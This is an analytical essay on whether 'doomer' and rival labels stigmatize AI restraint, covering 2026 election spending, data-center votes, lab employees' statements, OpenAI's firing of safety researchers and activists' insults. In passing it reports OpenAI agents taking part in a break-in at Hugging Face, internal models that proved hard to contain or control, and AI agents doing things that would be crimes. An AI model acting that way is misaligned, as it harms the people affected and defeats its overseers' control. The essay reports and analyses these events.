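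Its rival, Public First, favored stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Basu also reported that David Sacks had given his blessing to a midterm operation of more than $100 million meant to punish candidates who favored tougher regulation.

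The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law regulating advanced AI. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gave a lower combined total of $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

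Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the nomination went to Micah Lasher, another advocate of AI rules who had campaigned on AI safety. Lasher would have had good reason to avoid the subject if Democratic primary voters had considered a wish for restraint disreputable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI." The result is consistent with his claim, although losing candidates often look for consolation.

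The network was more cautious after that. By late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Campaign finance experts told Sledge they thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The most the groups spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline."

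Graham's defeat is weak evidence on its own. Democrats gained seven Senate seats, according to projections carried the next morning by ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), and most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost. The losers included Republicans backed by Public First, which wanted stricter rules, so their party probably mattered more than their position on AI.

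The headline spending figures are also misleading. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine losses for the two industries' super PACs in the first twelve competitive races called. But about $170 million of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, including $64 million for one Senate race in Ohio. AI groups spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

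Groups' win rates don't mean much either. Fairshake, the main crypto group, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, so a high win rate would show little about whether voters share its views.

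The results are even weaker evidence about the word "doomer," because a super PAC can attack a candidate over any issue that might move votes, whether or not its donors care about it. A fair test of the label would compare similar districts where voters did and did not see advertisements that used it. The elections do show that candidates could campaign for AI rules without becoming unelectable, even in the most expensive race about those rules.

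Spending could still silence politicians without winning elections. White argues that crypto groups get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of being their next target. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might likewise decide not to write an AI bill. Sacks's allies hoped for that effect, but election results would not show it. Records of bills that legislators drafted and then dropped would be better evidence.

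### Data centers on the ballot

Voters were much clearer about data centers. On the same day, the side opposing them won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference in these votes between Democratic and Republican areas. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed having a data center built in their community.

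These votes were a form of restraint, since companies need data centers to train and run AI. But voters mostly cited electricity bills, water and the environment. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" places where nobody works. Someone who votes against a data center for such reasons may never have heard the word "decel" and doesn't need to defend a forecast about superintelligence. The labels are aimed at a small group with an unusual argument, and they do little to discredit or silence this much larger opposition.

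*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. Both this and Buchanan's figure of 1 percent could be true if the anger mattered in a few places, or if people already voting Democratic gave it as one more reason.

### Republicans who disagreed with Trump

Elected Republicans had more to lose than voters by contradicting the president, but more than a dozen of them told the news network MS NOW in September that they took the risks of AI seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) quotes Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina as saying "It's not a hoax" and Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota as calling Trump's stance "the least popular position in America." It also quotes Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana on "The Terminator risk," the possibility that AI systems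 might become something like an independent species and stop working for people.

Kennedy's remark is close to what Sacks meant by a doomer narrative, including the science fiction. Kennedy, a conservative senator from a conservative state, evidently thought he could say it in public. Other Republicans offered proposals, including Josh Hawley, who had introduced a bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal to create a federal program for evaluating advanced AI.

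This is good evidence that the labels had not silenced Republicans in Congress, but it was a fairly safe time to speak out. Tillis was retiring, and neither Cramer nor Kennedy was up for election in 2026. Nearly all of that year's primaries were over, so Trump could not punish anyone by backing a rival until 2028. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who depended on Trump's support to run the House, defended him. Johnson said Trump was denying only that everyone would be dead in ten years, and suggested that the alarm was connected to the coming election.

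Candidates in close races also moved away from the president. Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI," a statement that would have led people to call a start-up founder a "decel." Susan Collins of Maine more cautiously called for balancing AI's promise with its risks. The morning after the election, she was behind by 46 to 54 percent with most votes counted, but so many Republicans lost that we could learn little from her defeat about the effect of that statement. Hashim and colleagues also noticed that a group Trump funded had attacked a Democrat in Colorado for supporting data centers. The president's allies seem to have thought this would win more votes than attacking an opponent for resisting them.

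### What laboratory employees say publicly

In 2026 about 1,337 people who work at AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, even though they depend on the technology industry for their jobs and are therefore the most likely to hide a view it despises. *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark printed in full in *Import AI 467*, warns of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

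The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other companies. They included chief scientists, co-founders and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. An employee whose boss has signed takes little risk by signing too. The statement therefore shows that asking for the *ability* to slow down had become respectable in the laboratories, three years after accelerationists celebrated the supposed defeat of the "doomers" at OpenAI.

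It shows less about stronger opinions. The text does not mention extinction or ask any company to slow down or stop. The people who wrote it may have believed no more than it says. Or they may have chosen mild language, either to collect more names, as petition organizers usually do, or because they were afraid of sounding like doomers. The text alone does not show which of these explanations is right.

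A few employees did say more under their own names. Coxon resigned before speaking, but Dan Selsam still worked at OpenAI when he warned about pacing. Others expected to be penalized, as Joshua Achiam had when he criticized OpenAI's subpoenas.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they violated its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside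 evaluator, and answered that talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that builds powerful models has good reason to control who hears about their weaknesses, and a researcher can break a sensible rule for a good purpose. OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger if it usually fired employees who shared equally sensitive information for other reasons, such as impressing a customer or a future employer, and weak if it usually just warned them.

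Selsam had publicly predicted disaster a few weeks earlier and was not among the three people dismissed, which suggests that OpenAI was not simply removing people with alarming opinions. On either account, the dismissals had to do with how information left the company. They are therefore poor evidence of a stigma on doomers, though they may be evidence of a different danger for people who help outsiders check a company's work.

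Colleagues may have become more cautious whatever the reason for the firings. The three fired researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety. An employee who can't tell exactly which conversation got Korbak fired has to avoid more conversations than the rule forbids. People can come to censor themselves this way without anyone using an insult. But the researchers were describing a fear about other people's silence, and they had an interest in showing that the company had done harm.

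### A gap between private and public opinion

Axios reported on November 24 that, in private, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop.

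"Training should stop" goes well beyond *Pacing the Frontier*. If some signatories privately wanted a halt, they had asked in public for much less than they wanted. However, "many" is imprecise, and the employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Some people may also have changed their minds after the statement, as the models became more powerful.

Employees at AI companies have reasons to keep quiet besides fear of being called doomers. Their confidentiality agreements cover information about how unreleased models fail. Many own shares that would lose value if the public decided the company's best products were unusable. Some may think they can do more good by arguing inside the company.

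When Axios asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the worry, neither treated it as shameful. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. By then, employees who wanted a slower pace were close to their employers' stated position, so any stigma inside these two companies probably fell on those who wanted to stop altogether.

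Researchers could estimate how many people hide their support for restraint by using a list experiment, a method often used for embarrassing opinions. They would give half of a company's staff four harmless statements and ask only how many they agreed with, not which ones. The other half would get the same four and a fifth, "We should stop training more powerful models." If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30 percent of the staff would agree with the fifth, though nobody would have revealed their own answer. If only 10 percent agreed when asked directly under their own names, roughly 20 percent of the staff would be hiding the view. To find out whether they were hiding it from fear of the label or from loyalty, the researchers could ask a third group directly but anonymously, and then ask those who agreed what they thought would happen if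 their colleagues knew.

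## Stigma aimed at those who build superintelligence

Some opponents of superintelligence want people to see building it as shameful. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for restraint, described this approach in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). When the host asked whether regulation was still possible, Tegmark pointed to human cloning, which he said could have been very profitable but "got super stigmatized and eventually banned."

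Human cloning is a partly encouraging precedent. Congress never banned it, yet no American scientist is known to have produced a human clone, so disgust may have helped prevent it, as laws did elsewhere. But cloning a person was also difficult, and no industry depended on it. AI companies already have customers, investors and employees who would lose a great deal if the companies' work became disreputable.

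### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute publicly tried to create such a norm with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories included five Nobel laureates and the two most-cited scientists in history, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) reported some of the less expected names.

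The institute said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of the opposition to a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. If most engineers in an office privately think superintelligence is too dangerous to build, but each believes the others disagree, they will all keep quiet. A public list of respected names could change what they believe about one another. Stigma depends on the same kind of knowledge, because people are more willing to shun someone when they expect others to approve.

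The 2025 statement condemns an act without insulting anyone, much as campaigners for the nuclear taboo condemned using the bomb. It is also less absolute than the 1949 annex Oppenheimer signed, which said that nobody should ever produce a hydrogen bomb. A signatory of the 2025 statement could later support building superintelligence without contradiction. But the text does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support, so an opponent could reasonably suspect that the ban would never end.

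Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, reported more than 29,000 signatures soon after publication, and a later count on the statement's website was 71,390. The signatures show opposition, but they don't show that builders lost standing. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not followed the same institute's call for a six-month pause in 2023. The companies did not abandon their goal after the new statement either, and within a year the president had made "Super Intelligence" the government's name for AI.

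### Critics who condemn different things

Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, signed the statement, and Turning Point USA introduced Bengio and Hinton to its readers as AI pioneers. Hostility to superintelligence was evidently acceptable to at least some of the populist right, though Turning Point USA's coverage of the statement did not amount to an endorsement.

Left-wing critics often condemn the companies' arrogance. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticizes technology "prophets" who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Tegmark says company leaders have told him privately that superintelligence is coming and is "so dangerous that only I can do it safely." This is secondhand testimony from an opponent, though it resembles what some of these leaders have said publicly. Critics who think superintelligence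 is a fantasy can call the people trying to build it greedy or deluded, but can't consistently accuse them of endangering humanity by building it.

Pope Leo XIV has criticized AI more broadly. *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026) notes that he had been talking about a pause long before the alarm of September 2026. In August he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). Three days later he warned that decisions about human life "are being entrusted to machines" (Hale, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments*). That warning applies as much to a simple program that ranks hospital patients as to a superintelligence.

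The pope's moral authority might make religious employees more willing to object to their work. But *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) describes the growing appeal to technology leaders of *Magnifica Humanitas*, his formal letter of Church teaching on AI. Since a co-founder of Microsoft has endorsed the letter, its rebuke probably doesn't make many people in technology feel like outcasts.

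### "Denier," "pro-extinctionist" and "mass murderer"

Opponents of the accelerationists have produced insults of their own, and these run different views together just as "doomer" does.

People on AI safety forums had suggested "denier" as a counterpart to "doomer" before Futrelle used it in September 2026. The word could describe someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, someone who thinks it would be safe, or someone who thinks its benefits are worth the danger, though this last person isn't denying anything. The comparison with climate change denial is also shaky, because an enormous number of measurements support the scientific consensus on climate. Some facts about AI are well documented too. Futrelle reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and someone who insisted that it never happened would be a denier, but someone who accepts the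 report and doubts that such agents could ever take over the world is disputing a forecast.

Critics can be more precise and condemn how a skeptic argues. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called the psychologist Steven Pinker's public writing "dishonorable," joking that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbade a duel. Pinker had denied making personal attacks. Whoever is right, a person could hold Pinker's opinions without arguing dishonorably.

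"Pro-extinctionist" and its variants are aimed at people who might welcome humanity's replacement. In November 2023, Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* called "extinctionist accelerationists" seemingly insane, and by May 2024 Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* was warning of a "pro-extinctionist ideology." A few people do hold something like this view. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who wants AI to become a "worthy successor" to humankind. It also repeats Tegmark's recollection that, at a party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life a desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told The Wall Street Journal that few people believed this but that those who did held very influential positions.

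Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* applies the label "pro-extinctionist" much more widely, to accelerationists, transhumanists (who want to transform human beings with technology) and longtermists (who give great moral weight to the distant future). The article concedes that many of them would vehemently reject the label. Its reasoning is that they would let "posthuman" beings replace our species, which would then be extinct. The definition is coherent, but most readers will take the label to mean a wish for mass death. The definition also puts someone who imagines our descendants changing slowly over thousands of years, with nobody harmed, in the same category as someone who would hand the planet to machines tomorrow. And since many longtermists have devoted themselves to preventing extinction from AI, the same person can be called a "doomer" by David Sacks and a "pro-extinctionist"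 by Truthdig.

By early 2026 some activists were also using the label "mass murderer." Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, said people had called him this every time he wrote about existential risk in recent months. He blamed a fringe of the movement that wants to pause or stop AI. Accelerationists had already made a similar accusation against people who wanted to slow AI. In 2023 Andreessen called deaths that faster AI development could have prevented "a form of murder."

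Murder normally requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and nobody has shown that AI researchers have such an intention. One commenter on LessWrong suggested "mass manslaughterer," but manslaughter requires a death. A better comparison is reckless endangerment, the crime of exposing people to a serious risk whether or not it harms them. To someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10 percent, the work has an expected toll of more than 800 million lives, so a very harsh word can seem accurate. But Ball had been writing about AI, not building it, and Hubinger's job is to make AI safer.

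### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 someone allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an issue of Transformer's weekly newsletter, covered the argument that followed. Altman wrote that fear of AI was "justified" but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics." Transformer's Shakeel Hashim found this hard to reconcile with Altman's apparent suggestion that a critical article was to blame. Altman replied that he had chosen a word badly on a difficult day.

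Ball argued that the language he had encountered "always had the potential to cause violence." Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that society can't let "the whim of any madman" decide what people may say about important matters. Yudkowsky was mostly defending people's ability to say that AI may kill everyone, which they need to have if it might be true. Ball mostly objected to calling individuals murderers, which gives people someone to hate and adds no information about the danger. A person could accept both arguments by stating the risk fully without calling anyone a murderer.

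The writer Sarah Haider thought that some damage would remain even then. In her view, people who warn of extinction have to speak truthfully and are not guilty of the attack, but they "can't pretend they had nothing to do with it," and would discredit themselves by trying. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, used the occasion to criticize the "Doomers" for a dark view of humanity and said some of the conversation was not responsible. One violent person can add to the stigma on a whole movement, as a few Communists did for SANE.

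Whether the rhetoric contributed to this attack depends on what the attacker had read and believed, and on whether he would have attacked someone else without it. The fear could have come from Altman as well as from activists. Altman had warned for years that AI might end humanity, and the journalist Kyle Chayka observed that people who often hear such things from a company about its own product "just might start to believe" them.

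### Whether condemnation makes restraint more likely

The LessWrong post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argued that hostile talk increases the danger from AI, because telling groups that they are enemies makes them expect bad faith from each other, so they stop looking for agreements and become more likely to fight. Its example was a message from Yudkowsky to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, which said that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could.

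The earlier example of companies A and B, which both most prefer joint restraint, shows how this could happen. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will slow down. Slowing is worth 1.8 to A and racing is worth 1.6, so A slows. If hostile talk lowers A's estimate to 40 percent, slowing is worth 1.2 and racing is worth 1.4, so A races.

But condemnation can also make racing less attractive. Suppose racing became so disgraceful that a company that raced lost staff and customers worth 0.4 to it. Racing would then be worth only 1.0 to A at the lower estimate, and A would slow after all. It would slow whenever it thought B had more than a 30 percent chance of slowing. Condemnation has this effect only if it is aimed at racing. If people despise A for building AI at all, A loses 0.4 whether it races or slows, and its choice stays the same.

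Several people who replied to the post defended condemnation. One argued that moral disapproval, along with the threat of punishment, deters some people from murder, so activists should not give it up for fear of creating a bad atmosphere. Another wrote that nobody will believe you fear extinction if you won't call the people causing it enemies. A third worried that avoiding talk of enmity would hide real hostility, such as that between Altman and Dario Amodei, from officials who were counting on the two to cooperate.

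The nuclear taboo supports the general idea that norms need moral condemnation. But that condemnation fell mainly on using the bomb, so a leader could avoid it by not using the bomb.

Other commenters thought that accusing researchers of murder was a poor way to persuade them. Someone who is called evil may stop listening, or decide that they might as well behave badly in other ways. The reply was that researchers were the wrong audience, because companies could always find replacements if they paid enough, and only a broad movement could stop the companies. If so, insulting researchers may do little harm, but the movement would still need voters, and some of them may dislike hearing an engineer called a murderer.

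### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio tried to persuade the researchers themselves in an open letter on October 8, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He addressed people he had trained and people who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had dismissed colleagues' warnings for years because he "couldn't face the fact" that his life's work could do harm. He rejected the argument that each company has to win the race because its rivals would be less responsible, and wrote that safety work inside the companies was not slowing them enough.

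Bengio said he was not judging people who stayed, and granted that there were "real reasons to continue." Still, he asked them whether they wanted to belong to an effort that might be pushing humanity toward the brink, and it is hard not to hear some reproach in that question. By including himself in the criticism, he made it easier for readers to accept it without feeling like outcasts.

One objection is that the people who take his advice will be those most likely to object from inside. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 would resist a reckless release. If 60 of those 100 leave and only 5 percent of their replacements would resist, the company is left with 43 who would. Those who leave also lose access to unreleased models and to colleagues who might have listened to them. Bengio acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

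How much this matters depends on whether the 100 could have stopped the release. Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. If he is right, an objector at one company can do little about the cause. Objectors also can't always choose to stay, since OpenAI fired the three safety researchers. Those who leave can still have some influence. Benton was moving to METR, the outside evaluator, where he could still examine the companies' systems and speak more freely about them.

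Bengio had an interest in the answer too. He had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safe AI, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He told readers that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and "people like you." His interest does not make his argument wrong, and the same is true of company leaders who ask for regulation.

### What builders have lost

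A stigma should harm its targets, but the harm to AI companies has mostly been unrelated to superintelligence. Coxon and Benton did resign over the danger. Futrelle reports that an Anthropic researcher (probably Benton) and a Google DeepMind researcher announced on the same September weekend that they were leaving for METR. These are serious losses for small safety teams, but far more people signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement than resigned. Researchers also leave for other reasons. Matthew Botvinick said he left Google DeepMind because of pressure to avoid work that might upset the Trump administration.

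The companies could still attract prominent people and money. In the same week as the argument over the attack on Altman's home, Transformer reported that the chief executive of the drug company Novartis had joined Anthropic's board, that the philosopher Henry Shevlin was joining Google DeepMind, and that investors had reportedly made offers valuing Anthropic at up to $800 billion. Researchers could get better evidence by asking recent graduates who refused an offer from a leading AI company why they did so, and comparing the answers with those from before 2025.

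It is hard to find a customer that left an AI company because the company was trying to build superintelligence. The clearest case of lost contracts is Anthropic's with the US government, which punished the company for limiting how its AI could be used.

Local opposition has hurt the industry more. A Washington Post poll cited by Transformer found that support for data centers among Virginia voters fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that San Francisco, New York State, the Canadian city of Hamilton and Thailand have all temporarily halted data center construction. Whatever the neighbors' reasons, a company that can't build data centers can't easily train larger models. But a company could satisfy many of the objectors by making its data centers cleaner and quieter, and still pursue superintelligence.

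### What anti-AI slogans refer to

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" does not refer to a single thing. People use the word for a method, a chatbot, an industry's buildings or an imagined future machine, and often switch between these meanings without noticing. At protests, posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. A vandal wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Hostility to "AI" had thus reached an institute founded by Bengio, one of the best-known advocates of restraint.

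They also compare the alarm about AI to a moral panic, in which the public directs its anxieties at a "folk devil," usually a marginal group. In this case, they argue, the industry's own leaders spread much of the fear, and the folk devil is a fictional, all-powerful machine. The comparison is a useful warning for anyone who wants to stigmatize the builders, because people who blame "AI" for the break-in at Hugging Face may forget to ask what OpenAI did wrong.

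Luccioni and LaCroix's argument is weaker as a reason to dismiss the risk of extinction. An ambiguous word can still refer to something dangerous, so they would need separate evidence that superintelligence is not. The Statement on Superintelligence also avoids much of the confusion they describe. It praises AI tools and defines what it opposes as systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

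The clearest stigma in their evidence falls on people who use AI. In one 2026 study they cite, 99 percent of the visual artists surveyed disliked AI and 85 percent refused to use it. Writers have lost book deals, prizes and jobs because readers suspected them of using it. Black and other nonwhite authors have been disproportionately accused, and AI-text detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. People label these writers, stereotype them as lazy or dishonest, and impose real losses on them. But a novelist accused of using a chatbot isn't building superintelligence, and researchers who build it don't risk similar losses among their colleagues.

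Polls could separate a stigma on building superintelligence from a general dislike of AI by asking respondents how they would feel if a son or daughter took a job at a company that makes medical imaging software, one that makes ordinary chatbots, or one that says it is building superintelligence. Equal disapproval of all three would reflect a dislike of AI, so only extra disapproval of the third would show a stigma on superintelligence.

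### Audiences abroad

Foreign governments have listened respectfully to warnings about AI without treating its builders as disreputable. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September 2026, Bengio said that AI agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that companies admitted the risk of catastrophe but had no convincing solution. He says Altman and Amodei gave the council very similar speeches. Diplomats would be unlikely to want the two men's advice if they saw them as something like arms smugglers.

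Governments also continue to support the industry. Transformer reported that Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in April and planned to have its AI Security Institute, which tests AI for dangers, help evaluate them.

China was also among the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit, held in Britain in November 2023. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," whether intended or not. It listed problems of control, in which a model does not do what people intend, among the possible causes. Chinese officials therefore have little reason to dismiss the fear of losing control of AI as an odd foreign idea.

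The declaration is weaker evidence that building superintelligence has become shameful in China. It also praised AI's potential benefits and blamed nobody for building it, so a government could sign without criticizing its own companies. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese officials began to criticize Chinese companies for pursuing superintelligence, or if those companies stopped announcing it as a goal.
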